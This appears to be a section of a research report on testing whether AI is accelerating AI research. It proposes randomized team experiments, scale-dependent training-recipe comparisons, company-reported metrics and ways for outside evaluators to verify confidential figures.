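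Toner and colleagues found that people at the workshop often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. The report describes four of these ideas.

| Picture | What AI does | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | It keeps accelerating, because AI soon overcomes each bottleneck |
| Fizzle | A growing share of research | It levels off early, because each improvement yields too little to drive the next |
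| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work but not others | The work that AI can't do limits the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | A growing share of existing tasks | It may be fast, but people keep finding new work that only they can do |

AI takes over more of today's tasks in all four pictures, so a rise in the share of code that AI writes is little help in choosing between them. Amdahl's law, from computer science, shows why. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI on that half could not make the job more than twice as fast.

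If both sides record their predictions, researchers can check in advance whether an outcome is worth measuring. Suppose an optimist gives a 95% chance that AI will write nearly all of a company's code next year, and a sceptic gives 90%. If it happens, the evidence favours the optimist by only 95 to 90. Now suppose the optimist gives a 60% chance that research teams will work at least 1.5 times as fast with a newer model, and the sceptic gives 10%. A speedup that large would favour the optimist by 6 to 1, and anything less would favour the sceptic by 9 to 4.

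The disagreements in earlier sections suggest three outcomes a test could measure. One is how much faster teams work with a newer model when they have the same chips. Another is whether that speedup depends on how many chips they have, which bears on whether compute will hold back an intelligence explosion. The third is whether the gain from better training methods depends on scale.

### Fixing the baseline, the analysis and the judges

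METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about how difficult benchmark tasks are. Anyone who sees the scores first could choose the assumption that gives the result they want. Before seeing the scores, the two sides should therefore agree on the baseline period, the models to include and the curve to fit, and write the analysis code together. Running the code on simulated data would show them whether it can detect the effect they care about. They should also agree on which results would be inconclusive.

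Human judges are necessary because automatic scores can make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. More recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

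Excluding work that judges reject can change the measured speedup considerably. Suppose teams with a newer model finish ten pieces of work in the time that teams with an older one finish five. If judges reject half of the work from the newer model and a fifth of the work from the older one, the teams have five and four accepted pieces, so the speedup is 1.25 instead of 2. The judges shouldn't know which model a team used, and each side of the disagreement should be able to veto a judge before the experiment starts.

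Researchers should repeat even a careful experiment with different people and tasks, because the results could vary as widely as *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* suggests.

### An experiment on research teams

Hardly anyone in AI research will now work without AI, but people will accept an older or newer model, as in METR's fixed-task pilot. A larger experiment could also vary research compute. Teams of two researchers would each have a week to reach a stated target, such as a 20% cut in the compute needed to train a small language model to a given loss. Each team would be randomly assigned either the best model of October 2025 or the best one today, and either 4 or 40 H100 chips. October 2025 is when METR's measured acceleration at Anthropic begins.

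The outcome is how long each team takes to reach the target. Unlike METR's pilot, this test counts time spent waiting for experiments, since more chips would shorten the wait. Teams that miss the target count as taking longer than a week. METR (2026) suggests short, intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade people to take part and follow the rules.

Comparing the two models at the same number of chips gives the research speedup without converting it from researcher uplift. The people in the dispute over Anthropic should expect different results. Suppose METR is right that Anthropic's pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. If software supplied half of the old growth and all of the increase, AI raised software's contribution from 0.7 to 1.5 times the old total pace, a speedup of 2.1. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute accounts for 45% of such a speedup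 on a logarithmic scale. If so, AI's own effect at fixed compute would be a speedup of 1.5.

The number of teams depends on how much their times vary. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that about two thirds of teams take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as a typical team. Then:

teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / (ln speedup)²

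The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a speedup of 1.5 requires about 35 teams with each model, and detecting a speedup of 1.2 requires about 170. Distinguishing a speedup of 2.1 from one of 1.5, which differ by a factor of 1.4, requires about 50 teams with each model.

The experiment can also show whether the speedup from the newer model depends on the number of chips, which statisticians call an interaction. If AI labour is of little use without more chips, the newer model will help teams with 40 chips much more than teams with 4. If AI labour can replace experiments, it will help the teams with 4 chips more. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the speedup is the same for both groups.

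The table shows what the CES formula predicts if the newer model doubles a team's effective labour, and if labour and compute are equally important at the lower budget.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup from the newer model with 4 chips | Speedup from the newer model with 40 chips | Ratio of the speedups | Teams needed to tell it from Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
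| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 56 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | – |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 115 |

Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates from company data correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows. A test with fairly few teams could distinguish between those two, but intermediate values would require more teams.

If every team did only one task, measuring an interaction would take about four times as many teams as measuring an overall effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. The last column assumes a design that needs fewer teams, in which each team does four different tasks, one under each combination of model and chips, in random order. Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences in skill, which I assume make up half of the variation. However, a team may learn a trick from the newer model and reuse it when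 it has only the older one, which would make the speedup look smaller.

With 56 teams, this comes to 224 team-weeks. At $150 an hour, two people cost $12,000 a week. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips cost $1,440 or $14,400 a week, depending on the condition. Using the AI models adds $2,000, so the average team-week costs about $22,000 and the whole test costs about $5 million. Researchers from frontier companies would cost more.

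The same data would help estimate the labour exponent a, which caused most of the uncertainty in converting capability acceleration into researcher uplift. If Cobb-Douglas holds, ten times as many chips should make research 10^(1 − a) times as fast, which is 2 times if a is 0.7 and 5 times if a is 0.3. On the assumptions above, 56 teams would measure a to within about 0.05. If the estimate were 0.55, the uplift needed to double overall progress when software supplies half of the growth would be between about 6 and 9, compared with 5 to 39 if a could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The narrower range would apply only to research like the tasks in the experiment, which is a good reason to include several kinds of task.

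### An experiment on training recipes

The other experiment tests whether gains measured on large models apply to smaller ones. Researchers train models with an old recipe and a new one at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. A recipe includes the network's design, the training algorithm, the training text and the rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more text. The old recipe could be a standard one from 2023, and the new one could be the best with public details. Neither should use text written by a stronger model, because the compute budget would leave out the compute used to build that model.

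At each scale, the researchers measure the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain over the old one. They compare the models by loss on text published after both training sets were collected, because the smallest models would score close to zero on many benchmarks. They plot log gain against log compute and fit a straight line. In the formula for scale-dependent gains, the slope of this line is b/a − 1, where a and b are the scaling exponents of the old and new recipes.

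A slope of 0.2 means that the gain grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 6.3 from the smallest model to the largest. The gains that Chan and colleagues cite for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers imply a slope of about 0.4. Evidence from recent model families suggests a slope nearer 0.

Suppose one forecaster predicts a constant gain, with a slope of 0, and another predicts a rising gain, with a slope of 0.2. Each attaches a standard deviation of 0.05 to the prediction. The experiment then finds a slope of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.05. These numbers are illustrative. The evidence in favour of the rising gain is:

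likelihood ratio = exp[(0.15² − 0.05²) / (2 × (0.05² + 0.05²))] = e² ≈ 7

The result is 0.15 away from one prediction and 0.05 away from the other. The denominator combines the forecasters' uncertainty with the measurement error. A reader who had thought the two predictions equally likely should now give the rising gain an 88% chance. A reader who had given it only a 10% chance should now give it 45%, which is much higher but still below half.

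A slope of 0.10 would favour neither forecaster. If the forecaster who predicted a rising gain is right, there is about a three in four chance that the evidence will favour that view by at least 7 to 1, and less than a 2% chance that it will favour the other view as strongly. A more accurate experiment could give stronger evidence. If it reduced the standard error to 0.02, a slope of 0.15 would favour the rising gain by about 30 to 1.

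To measure the slope to within 0.05, the researchers need to know the gain at each scale to within a factor of about 1.4. Dropping the smallest and largest of the five scales would more than double the error in the slope. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a factor of 1.4 in the gain corresponds to only about 3% of the reducible loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, changing a single setting cut the loss of a small LSTM by 9%, so a poorly tuned old recipe could create a slope where none exists. The forecaster who expects a constant gain should be in charge of tuning the old recipe, since that person has the most to lose if it does badly.

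The planned runs may also be too small to measure the gain at the top of the range. If the gain is 3 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and rises with a slope of 0.15, it would be 12 at 10²² FLOP. The old recipe would then need 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match the new one, well beyond the largest planned run. The researchers could extrapolate the old recipe's curve, but it would be safer to train one more model with that recipe at 10²³ FLOP. They should also agree in advance which recipe's compute to plot on the horizontal axis, because a slope of 0.2 against the new recipe's compute becomes 0.17 against the old recipe's.

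The cost estimate below assumes that an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, that training achieves 40% of this, and that each chip costs $3 an hour.

| Training runs | Total FLOP | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs of each recipe at all five scales | 6.7 × 10²² | $140,000 |
| 30 tuning runs of each recipe at each of the four smaller scales | 6.7 × 10²² | $140,000 |
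| Five tuning runs of each recipe at 10²² FLOP | 10²³ | $210,000 |
| One run of the old recipe at 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ | $210,000 |

The chips would cost about $700,000. Three researchers working for six months, at a salary of $300,000 a year each, would add $450,000, for a total of about $1.15 million. A research institute or a government could easily afford that, and it is much cheaper than the experiment on teams.

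The result would apply only to the two recipes tested. A sensible extension would compare models with and without mixture of experts, since published estimates differ on whether its gain grows with compute. Another would change only the training text.

### What companies could report

Experiments measure one point in time, and models change within months. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track continuously. Several of these cover safety and human oversight of AI research. The table lists the ones most directly related to the speedup, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the information is.

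| Metric | What it would help to settle | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal use of AI and customers | Whether research compute grew faster after October 2025 | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | How much labour matters relative to compute | High | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether coding still takes half of their time, as Kwa assumes | Moderate | Low to moderate |
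| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Whether software progress has sped up | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers in each team | How much of the acceleration came from hiring | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Whether uplift is rising, and for which teams | High | Low |

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour's share of spending should roughly equal its exponent. But company accounts record the cost of running AI agents as compute, although the agents do the work of researchers. Suppose a company spends 20% of its research budget on staff, 30% on running AI agents and 50% on experiments. Counting only staff as labour suggests an exponent of 0.2, while counting the agents as well raises it to 0.5. The company therefore has to report its compute spending on agents and on experiments separately.

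Toner and colleagues suggest other indicators, including the share of a company's experiment compute that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI rather than by people. A rising share would suggest that managers trust AI's research taste enough to allocate scarce chips to it. Another indicator is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released.

Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics lag behind the automation they measure. They also warn that AI could take over nearly all research tasks without speeding up progress much if people still had to do one essential part. Automating that part could speed up progress dramatically while changing the metrics only slightly.

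### Checking confidential figures

Companies could have reasons to distort these figures. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and Toner and colleagues mention that a company might share information selectively to attract investors. Outsiders would have to check the figures without revealing commercial secrets.

AI companies have already given outside evaluators access similar to what this test would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies use them. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of staff, and had ten business days to test the model.

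Evaluators have had more trouble publishing what they find than getting access, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. It would be better for the company and the evaluator to agree before the assessment which figures will be published, whatever the results. The company could then object to publishing a type of figure that reveals too much, but couldn't withhold a particular result because it was unwelcome.

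Ratios would often be enough. To judge Tadepalli's argument, readers need to know how far Anthropic's research compute has risen above the old trend, not how many chips it uses for experiments. Rivals would learn little about Anthropic's methods from a single number of this kind.

An evaluator could check the ratio against the company's own records. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the jobs on a company's chips by purpose. If the evaluator gave every company the same software, the companies' figures would be comparable. The evaluator could then inspect a random sample of jobs to see whether the labels are right. For surveys, an outside organisation could ask the questions itself.

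Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. But there are so few frontier companies that each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a lot about the others. Toner and colleagues add that strict legal reporting duties could backfire, because companies that now share information informally with governments might let their lawyers decide what to disclose.

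### What these tests would leave open

Bottlenecks may appear only after AI has sped up research much further. Toner and colleagues note that if nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it is hard to know whether it doesn't exist or hasn't started to matter. The experiment on teams varies the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of about 20. A company whose AI researchers do a thousand times as much work on the same chips would be far outside that range, so even a clear result in favour of Cobb-Douglas wouldn't show that the formula still holds there.

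Both experiments also leave out work without clear feedback. They have targets that a computer can check, which research directors rarely have. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Some of this higher-level work may be testable, since Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI sometimes did better than human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work. But choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, and it takes years to find out whether a research programme was worth starting.

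The experiment on recipes also stops far below the frontier. Its largest planned comparison, at 10²² FLOP, uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. If the slope is 0.15 and stays the same, the gain grows by a further factor of 5.6 between those two scales. Given the error in the slope, that factor could be from 1.8 to 18. The slope could also change at scales that only the largest companies can afford to test.

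For reasons like these, Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Evidence about the top of their ladder may arrive only shortly before AI can do all of AI research. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each level to the next. A steady climb would give some warning but would not show how hard the last level is to reach.

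Forecasters who agree about speed might still disagree about consequences. The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.
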